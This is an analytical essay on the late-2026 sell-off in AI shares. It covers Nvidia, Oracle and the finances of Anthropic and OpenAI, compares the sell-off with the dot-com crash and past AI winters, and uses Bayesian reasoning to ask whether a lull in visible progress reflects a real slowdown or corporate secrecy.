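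If fewer data centres were built, chip orders would fall. Nvidia is especially exposed because three customers provide 54 per cent of its revenue. If the three are equally large, one of them halving its orders would cut Nvidia's revenue by 9 per cent. In November, however, Nvidia reported runaway demand and raised its revenue forecast for 2027. Its finance chief, Colette Kress, said on 1 December that its growth plans were intact despite the new export controls. The forecast may refer to Nvidia's financial year 2027, which ends in January 2027. If so, it covers very little of the period in which customers might react to the sell-off.

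Lenders lose money when a borrower fails and its assets sell for less than it owes, which can easily happen with chips because newer models soon make them obsolete. Suppose a company borrows $70 million against $100 million of chips. Three years later it goes bankrupt still owing $40 million, and the used chips sell for $15 million, so the lender loses $25 million. The lender will then charge the next borrower a higher rate or refuse to lend. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily for data centres, fell to its lowest share price in more than three years on 4 December. The fall shows that shareholders were worried, but it does not mean that Oracle defaulted.

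Anthropic was under no immediate pressure to cut research, though doing so would be a tempting way to save money, since research uses most of its computing power and brings in no revenue until it leads to a better product. Mowshowitz calculated from Anthropic's prospectus that it had $131 billion available before the offering. Together with the $117.6 billion it raised in November, that would cover the computing payments due by September 2027 about three and a half times, but only a little over a quarter of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed in total. About half of that total falls due by the end of 2030.

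Anthropic had also been hiring quickly before the sell-off. Mint reports that its revenue per employee was $6.6 million in the twelve months to September, up from $1.4 million the year before. Given the company's revenue, that implies an average staff of a little over 5,000, up from about 2,000. The estimate includes salespeople as well as researchers, and it stops in September, so it could not show a hiring freeze in November.

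### Revenue and the case against the boom

Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, published "The great Generative AI unraveling" on 13 November, the day after Huang left. He has argued since 2023 that generative AI may be too unreliable ever to earn what investors expect. In June, four months before Nvidia's peak, Zitron had called the boom an investment frenzy built on hype and deceit. He estimated that lenders were issuing barely $250 billion of data-centre debt a year, while the announced projects would need $500 billion to $1 trillion. He also argued that Anthropic could pay for its computing only if it met its own projection of $174 billion in revenue in 2029.

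The latest figures from OpenAI support the sceptics. Its annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) was about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20 per cent below its internal target. This was roughly the same as two months earlier, after a muted response to its newest model, GPT-6.2. In September Axios had reported nearly $70 billion, so either one of the reports is wrong or the figures measure different things. Investors who had relied on the higher figure had good reason to be alarmed.

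Anthropic's revenue, by contrast, is growing fast. The company reports $17.0 billion for the third quarter, more than twelve times as much as a year earlier, and over 11,900 customers that had each spent at least $100,000 in the previous twelve months. By the end of October its annualised revenue was $81 billion, up $10 billion in a month. To reach $174 billion by 2029, it would have to grow by about 30 per cent a year, far more slowly than it has been growing. OpenAI's standstill may therefore reflect customers moving to a rival rather than losing interest in AI. But Anthropic's known computing commitments have more than doubled from about $375 billion since Zitron wrote, so it now needs more revenue than he thought.

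Anthropic earns more from its paying customers than it spends on serving them, although critics often say that AI companies lose money on every customer. In the first half of 2026, these customers paid Anthropic $16.3 billion, and it spent $2.4 billion on serving them. According to Tom's Hardware, it kept 85 cents of each dollar after computing costs for those customers, and 66 cents after partner fees and marketing were also deducted. A year earlier, it kept 12 cents and 2 cents. These figures leave out the cost of training the models, which Anthropic must keep paying to stay competitive.

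Anthropic's reported losses can mislead as well. Of its $80.7 billion net loss for the half-year, $72.4 billion came from a rise in the value of notes that investors could convert into its shares, and this used no cash. Its operating loss for the half-year was $693 million. It then had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after an operating profit of $974 million in the second. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) attributes the third-quarter loss to $5 billion of computing capacity that the company rented at short notice, which it would not have needed if it had too few customers.

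The sceptics are therefore wrong about demand, at least for Anthropic, but they may be right about the investment. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest computing deals will cost an average of about $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, while its annualised revenue in October was $81 billion. Anthropic and OpenAI together were taking in about $131 billion a year. If they alone had to provide the $2 trillion in annual revenue that Bain says the industry needs by 2030, their revenue would have to double every year for four years. Other companies will earn some of it, but few businesses of that size have grown so fast.

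### The comparison with 2000

Mackintosh compared the sell-off with the bursting of the dot-com bubble, the boom in internet shares that ended in March 2000. He took technology companies that existed in both periods and measured how far each had fallen from its high by the end of 2000 and by late November 2026:

| Company | 2000 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Intel | −60% | −64% |
| Oracle | −37% | −60% |
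| Cisco | −52% | −30% |
| Micron | −63% | −53% |
| Qualcomm | −54% | −42% |
| Seagate | −37% | −60% |
| Nvidia | −62% | −48% |

The average fall was 52 per cent in 2000 and 51 per cent in 2026, but the list includes only companies that survived the earlier crash, which makes 2000 look milder than it was. The Nasdaq had fallen 51 per cent from its peak by the end of 2000, compared with 17.9 per cent by 20 November 2026. Shares were also cheaper this time. On 1 December the S&P 500 cost about 17 times the profits analysts expected for the coming year, against about 25 times in March 2000.

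The worst of the dot-com crash came later. Shares in Cisco, which makes network equipment, had already halved when they halved again in the first three months of 2001, and they did not regain their 2000 high until December 2025. The Nasdaq reached its low in October 2002, 78 per cent below its peak. By then the crash had contributed to a recession, which hurt companies with no connection to the internet. Mackintosh noted that the economy still looked robust in late November 2026, and concluded that a "mini-bubble" in data centres and their suppliers had burst but that nobody could tell whether a larger one was deflating. Two weeks later, official figures showed that American employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, although the unemployment rate fell to 4 per cent.

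Internet use kept growing throughout the dot-com crash. The Pew Research Center found that 52 per cent of American adults were online in 2000, 59 per cent in 2002 and 68 per cent in 2005. Worldwide, the number of users rose from about 400 million in 2000 to about a billion in 2005. American online retail sales grew from roughly $28 billion in 2000 to $45 billion in 2002, even as investors abandoned the companies that had promised that growth. Google made its first annual profit in 2001.

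Money and people did leave the industry. American venture capital investment fell from about $105 billion in 2000 to about $20 billion in 2003. The number of new computer science majors at North American universities had halved by 2006, according to the Computing Research Association. Telecommunications companies that had laid too much fibre-optic cable went bankrupt, and newcomers bought the cable cheaply and used it for decades.

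An AI crash would leave less useful equipment behind. Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, cited by the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that a glut of three-year-old chips would not help newcomers much, because the large companies could still afford the latest ones. Heavy use also wears the chips out. Long-distance power lines and some of the new power plants would keep their value, because other customers need electricity. The trained models would also keep their value, because they do not wear out. If the developers had released them openly, anyone could run them on cheap second-hand chips.

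## How the cases compare, and how to read a fall in visible progress

By December 2026 AI shares had lost a lot of value, but nobody had shown that the research was slowing. Earlier falls in visible progress had several causes, and some involved no loss of money.

| Case | Funders | Promise | What the public saw | What the technology could do | What ended or continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, 1954–66 | American agencies | Usable translation within five years | A famous demonstration, then a damning report | Poor drafts that people had to correct | Most American funding ended; Systran continued |
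| Speech recognition, 1971–2016 | ARPA, IBM and others | A 1,000-word system by 1976 | Little news for long periods | Steadily fewer errors on shared tests | ARPA's first programme ended; statistical research continued |
| British AI, 1971–82 | Science Research Council | Robots with general abilities | Lighthill's criticism | Success on narrow subjects | Hopes of a large programme ended; smaller projects continued |
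| Expert systems and Lisp machines, 1980–93 | Governments and companies | Expert skill from a few hundred rules | A sales boom, then failures | Useful work on narrow, repetitive tasks | Lisp machines ended; rules continued under other names |
| Driverless cars, 2015–26 | Carmakers, Alphabet, investors | Driverless taxis by 2019 to 2021 | Missed dates and closures | A growing service in mapped areas | Argo and Cruise ended; Waymo continued |
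| Nuclear fission, 1939–45 | Universities, then governments | None in public | Papers disappeared | Reactors and bombs | Publication ended; secret work continued |
| Cryptography, 1970–97 | GCHQ, IBM | None in public | Almost nothing | Methods months or years ahead | Each lead ended when outsiders caught up |
| Restricted AI models, 2019–26 | AI companies and their investors | Release once it was safe | Announcements without access | Usually a few months ahead of public models | Most restrictions ended or loosened; some continue |
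| The supposed wall, 2024–25 | AI companies and their investors | Larger models would keep improving | Disappointing launches | Longer tasks, thanks to reasoning | Reliance on size alone ended; progress continued |
| AI mathematics, 2025–26 | AI companies | Solutions to open problems | Claims that few could check | Many apparently sound proofs, some errors | Work continues |
| AI shares, autumn 2026 | Technology companies, lenders, shareholders | Trillions in revenue | Nvidia down by almost half | No measured decline | The rally ended; spending continued |

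The secret projects could not disappoint the public because they had promised it nothing. Where sponsors withdrew, somebody had usually made a promise first, but the quality of the technology varied. Sponsors stopped funding machine translation when its output was poor, but they stopped funding driverless cars while Waymo was improving. Some research continued in every case, though this may be because historians write mostly about technologies that eventually recovered.

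### Five recurring conditions

*A brief history of AI* (2021) describes exaggerated promises as a recurring pattern in past winters. Four other conditions recur in the cases above: dependence on a few funders, a demonstration gap, a cheaper substitute and a critical official review. The scores below are rough judgements.

| Condition | Machine translation, 1966 | British AI, 1973 | Expert systems, 1987 | Driverless cars, 2022 | All AI, December 2026 |
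|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few funders | yes | yes | partly | partly | partly |
| Dated promises | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes |
| Demonstration gap | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly |
| Cheaper substitute | yes | no | yes | partly | partly |
| Critical official review | yes | yes | no | no | no |

Only the expert-systems slump became a lasting, field-wide winter, and it happened without an official review. The conditions are poor predictors on their own, because successful technologies can meet them too. Waymo, for example, depended on one rich parent company and missed its target dates.

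AI now has more sponsors than ARPA's laboratories had, but its funding still depends heavily on a few companies. OpenAI and Anthropic account for about half of the roughly $2 trillion order backlog at the five largest cloud companies, according to HK01's *高負債、高槓桿、高周轉*, a critical commentary from Hong Kong. The cloud companies' large profits from other businesses make them sturdier than a start-up. But Milmo, in the January 2026 Guardian article *‘We could hit a wall’*, cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that their own cash would cover only half of the $2.9 trillion to be spent on data centres by 2028. Pueyo (2026) writes in *Where Will AI Stocks Go from Here?* that Google had for the first time spent more cash than it brought in.

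Promises with deadlines are common in AI, and some are now contracts. HK01 reports that OpenAI has agreed to buy about $700 billion of computing from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle, and would have to increase its revenue more than tenfold in four years to pay for it. Dostert could miss his date for machine translation without owing anyone money, but OpenAI would owe its suppliers even if the technology worked and customers were slow to buy it.

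The demonstration gap is narrower than in most earlier cases. AI systems still failed about one in three attempts on structured tests, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), but unlike the Georgetown program, they have many ordinary users. According to British statistics quoted in Global Times' *As ‘AI bubble’ debate heats up, what’s the impact on China?*, 35 per cent of businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2026, up from 12 per cent in 2023. However, use does not guarantee growing revenue. Pueyo cites a finding by the bank UBS that 60 per cent of large companies were cutting their AI spending because their bills had risen so much.

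Open models are a possible cheaper substitute for frontier models. Truthdig's *The Economics Behind the Collapse of the AI Bubble* argues that Chinese open models can do most of what people want, so almost nobody needs the expensive frontier models. Anthropic's revenue is hard to reconcile with "almost nobody", but open models do put pressure on prices. As with Lisp machines, a cheap substitute could ruin the suppliers while customers kept using AI. An important difference is that, as Pueyo notes, developers often train cheap models on the answers of expensive ones, so if frontier developers ran out of money, the substitutes might improve more slowly too.

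No government or major sponsor has published a modern equivalent of the ALPAC findings. Huxiu counted 58 public warnings of an AI bubble by central banks, international bodies and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the previous decade. These warnings are mainly about prices and debt, and the institutions that issued them do not control research budgets. Credit ratings affect funding more directly. In July, S&P cut Oracle's rating to the lowest investment grade and named OpenAI as a key credit risk, according to HK01. A further cut would make Oracle's debt "junk", which many funds are not allowed to buy, and could reduce construction without anyone having judged the technology.

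### What 914 companies show

Huxiu's analysis covers 914 AI companies, 1,742 funding rounds and valuations, and 239 public promises with a target year. It says that companies, researchers and governments kept about 10 per cent of the promises on time. Its own breakdown accounts for only 124 of them:

| Outcome | Promises |
|---|---|
| Kept on time | 13 |
| Kept late | 5 |
| Partly kept | 17 |
| Not kept | 89 |
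| No outcome given | 115 |

The 10 per cent figure is 13 out of 124 promises. The other 115 of the 239 promises probably had target dates that had not yet passed. Elon Musk made 78 of the 239, so the count also depends heavily on one man's promises.

Huxiu advises readers to expect a three-year promise to take more than ten years. That is too pessimistic as a general rule, because it leaves out promises kept on time. The five promises kept late took 1.8 to 3.7 times as long as promised, which would mean about five to eleven years for a three-year promise. For the 89 promises still unkept, the median wait so far is 3.7 times the promised period, and nobody knows how many will be kept.

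Huxiu compared each AI branch's funding with the previous year's and found a fall of more than half in 14 of 84 comparisons. Funding for AI in business software and office automation fell 86 per cent in the two years after its 2021 peak, and funding for AI in medicine fell 75 per cent. Funding for computer vision fell 67 per cent after 2020. Meanwhile, funding for frontier models rose to $294.2 billion in the first eleven months of 2026. Huxiu concludes that investors have moved money between branches of AI but have not left the field as a whole since the late 1980s.

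The data fit that conclusion but don't prove it, because Huxiu did not follow individual investors from one branch to another. Huxiu reports that the pace of funding changed in 2025, when sovereign wealth funds, cloud companies and chip makers began to invest on a much larger scale. Much of the money in the new branch may therefore have come from new investors. Huxiu also chose prominent companies from industry rankings, stock-exchange lists and databases of failed firms, so it will have missed many small failures.

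Moving between branches of AI would be harder now. In 2026 AI received 82.7 per cent of American venture capital, up from 35.3 per cent in 2021, and most of that money went to frontier models. If funding for frontier models halved, AI would lose about $147 billion. Driverless cars, AI chips and AI drug discovery together received $43 billion in Huxiu's data for 2026, so their funding would have to more than quadruple to replace that loss.

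### Checking the investment totals

Huxiu's worldwide totals for private investment match Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), from which it took them. But Stanford HAI also publishes a broader total that includes mergers, minority stakes and share offerings, and this one fell much further:

| Year | Private investment | All corporate investment |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $145.4 billion | $360.7 billion |
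| 2022 | $113.0 billion | $253.3 billion |
| 2023 | $104.3 billion | $201.0 billion |
| 2024 | $151.5 billion | $253.0 billion |
| 2025 | $344.7 billion | $581.7 billion |

Private investment in AI fell 28 per cent between 2021 and 2023, and total corporate investment fell 44 per cent. Over the same period, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the public was discovering what AI could do. Anyone judging progress by investment would have wrongly concluded that AI was in trouble.

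S&P Global (2026) puts funding for AI companies in 2025 at over $200 billion, well below Stanford's figure. It also found that nine of 14 early leaders in generative AI had stalled, judged by the growth of their valuations, even as total funding rose sharply.

Private investment totals exclude debt, grants, government money and spending by listed companies, according to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence* (2024), which uses a different dataset. They would therefore miss Alphabet's or Microsoft's spending on data centres, and a winter could begin with cuts to those budgets while venture funding was still rising. The totals also understate investment in China, where Stanford HAI says government funds put an estimated $184 billion into AI companies between 2000 and 2023. A slump in American venture capital could therefore look worldwide when it was not.

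### Odds of another winter

In 2008, the editor of IEEE Intelligent Systems warned that an AI winter might arrive in the 2010s, according to *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* (2016). Instead, neural networks revived during that decade.

A forecast of an AI winter can only be tested if it defines one. A forecast published in March 2023 defined a winter as a fall of at least half in annual worldwide AI investment, and put the chance of one by 2030 at 5 per cent. Its argument was that earlier winters followed poor results, whereas people already wanted the new products. The most likely causes of a winter, according to the forecast, were that larger models stopped improving, that models could not cope with situations unlike their training data, or that developers ran out of good data. Larger models brought smaller gains in 2024, but investment more than doubled the following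 year, so smaller gains were not enough by themselves to cause a winter.

The forecast of five per cent looks low in December 2026. It predates borrowing by companies on today's scale, and investment that has risen so fast can also halve more easily. But half of 2025's private investment would be $172 billion, more than in any earlier year. Investment could meet the threshold and still be higher than in 2024, so a fair test would also require the fall to last and interest in the field to decline.

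Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, told the Guardian in January 2026 that there was "a clear possibility that we will hit a wall" and that this could cause a financial crash. He called stalled progress "a minority scenario", without giving a percentage. David Bader of the New Jersey Institute of Technology was more doubtful, and compared building ever larger systems of the present kind to trying to reach the moon with taller ladders. Both were talking mainly about capability, but a winter could also begin with a financial crisis unrelated to capability.

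The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, an assessment by a large group of experts under Bengio, gives no odds for how AI will progress by 2030. It lists as plausible that progress will slow or level off, continue at its present rate, or accelerate sharply if AI speeds up its own development. This range reflects real uncertainty, but almost any outcome would fit it. The project's earlier experience explains some of the caution. The group had found AI changing too fast for one report a year, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, and published an update in October 2025.

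Economic models suggest that the size of a bust matters as much as its probability. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) models a cycle in which suppliers respond to growing demand by building too much, then collapse. Demand later recovers and a new boom begins. In the unstable version of the model, each boom and bust is generally larger than the one before. The model doesn't predict when the next bust will come, and the paper acknowledges that past winters also had intellectual causes. But the amount of money at stake supports the concern about size, since no earlier AI boom involved hundreds of billions of dollars (Fortune, 2025).

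A milder fall is the more common expectation for 2027. In the Los Angeles Times' *The AI backlash has arrived. Silicon Valley refuses to blink* (2026), Jim Masturzo of Syzygy Asset Management called AI companies expensive but did not think a bubble was necessarily about to burst, although investment is expected to cool. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that a technology can survive and improve even if investors paid more for it than its profits will ever justify.

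### Limits on power, chips and computation

Progress could also slow while money is plentiful, if there is not enough electricity or hardware to buy. Stanford HAI puts the power capacity of AI data centres at 29.6 gigawatts, about as much as New York State uses at its peak. As of February 2026, developers had planned 190 gigawatts of data centres, more than six times that capacity.

If AI capacity doubled every year, it would reach 118 gigawatts in two years. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that all the world's data centres, including those not used for AI, would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 108 gigawatts. The figures are not strictly comparable, because data centres do not always run at full power, but annual doubling could not last long without far more electricity than the agency expected. Alberto's *11 Charts the AI Industry Doesn’t Want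 You to See (pt. 2)* also lists record data-centre cancellations, some of which may be due to local opposition or a lack of power.

The supply of chips is more fragile. One company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, mostly in Taiwan, though its American expansion began operating in 2025. A war or an earthquake in Taiwan could suddenly stop the supply, even at the height of interest in AI.

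In August 2024, Epoch AI combined such constraints and estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's, would probably be feasible by 2030, and that power and chips were the tightest limits. By the power law for pre-training, an increase that large would cut the reducible prediction error by about 37 per cent. Epoch's estimate is now over two years old and assumes that someone would pay hundreds of billions of dollars for the run. It allows for training runs to keep growing through the late 2020s, but gives no reason to expect the same pace afterwards. Better training methods, such as those behind o1, could still bring gains without a larger run.

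### Weighing the explanations

Suppose AI companies announce little of interest for a year. Before looking at further evidence, an observer assigns a 50 per cent probability to a real slowdown, 25 per cent to companies withholding results, and 25 per cent to results that outsiders cannot easily judge. These probabilities are invented for illustration.

The observer then learns that the companies are buying more computers. She thinks this had a 30 per cent chance of happening if progress had really slowed, and an 80 per cent chance under each of the other explanations. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the matching chance:

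- slowdown: 0.50 × 0.3 = 0.15
- withholding: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20
- hard-to-judge results: 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20

These add up to 0.55. Dividing each by the total gives 27, 36 and 36 per cent.

Next, independent tests show no improvement. She considers this 90 per cent likely after a slowdown. She gives it 50 per cent under withholding, because testers may not have the best models, and only 20 per cent if the results are merely hard to judge, because good specialist tests should register them. The same calculation gives the last column:

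| Explanation | At the start | After rising computer purchases | After flat tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real slowdown | 50% | 27% | 49% |
| Withholding | 25% | 36% | 36% |
| Hard-to-judge results | 25% | 36% | 15% |

The probability of a slowdown ends almost where it began because the two pieces of evidence, though both informative, pointed in opposite directions. It became more likely that results are being withheld, and less likely that they are just hard to judge.

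The answer depends on several details. Companies order computers a year or more ahead, so purchases could keep rising for some time after progress stopped. If the observer therefore raised the first likelihood for a slowdown from 0.3 to 0.6, the final probability of a slowdown would be 66 per cent. If the flat tests turned out to be saturated, they would have been flat under every explanation, so she should go back to the middle column. The calculation also treats the two observations as independent, which would be wrong if, for example, the same shortage of money affected both purchases and tests.

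A full list of explanations for a fall in visible progress would include deliberate pauses and corrected expectations. Pauses may deserve more weight in 2027 than before. According to the Los Angeles Times, Dario Amodei rejected a halt to AI development in an essay in early December but wrote that the industry should "slow down enough to navigate it safely".

### When secrecy explains everything

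Withholding is a tempting explanation for a fall in visible progress because it can be made to fit almost any fact. Someone who believes it can conclude that a company buying more chips is training a secret model, and that one buying fewer has found a secret method that needs less computation. They can also take silence as a sign that the company is hiding something, and a dull product launch as an attempt to distract from it.

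The rules of probability forbid this. Under any one explanation, the chances of all the possible observations must add up to 100 per cent. Someone who thinks withholding makes flat test results 90 per cent likely must accept that it makes rising results at most 10 per cent likely, and must consider withholding less probable if the results rise.

Ignoring the rule quickly produces false confidence. Suppose an observer starts out 25 per cent sure that there has been a secret breakthrough. Whatever happens, he judges that it was 90 per cent likely if there has been one and 50 per cent likely if there hasn't. Each observation then multiplies his odds by 1.8, so after five he is 86 per cent sure, and he would have been just as sure if the news had been the opposite each time.

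Anyone who attributes a fall in visible progress to secrecy should therefore decide in advance what would count as evidence against that explanation. For example, outside inspectors with access to internal models might find nothing much better than the public ones. Researchers might leave for rivals that then produce nothing new. A company short of money might go a year without selling the superior model it supposedly has. A long slowdown would also be evidence against secrecy, because most known AI models stayed inside their companies for only a few weeks or months. Withholding can easily explain a few months without visible progress, but it is a poor explanation for three such years at several competing companies.

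People who expect a slowdown also make their theory impossible to disprove if they attribute every higher score to memorised answers, every new proof to human help and every rise in revenue to circular deals. Each of these objections has been right at least once, so each needs checking against the particular result.
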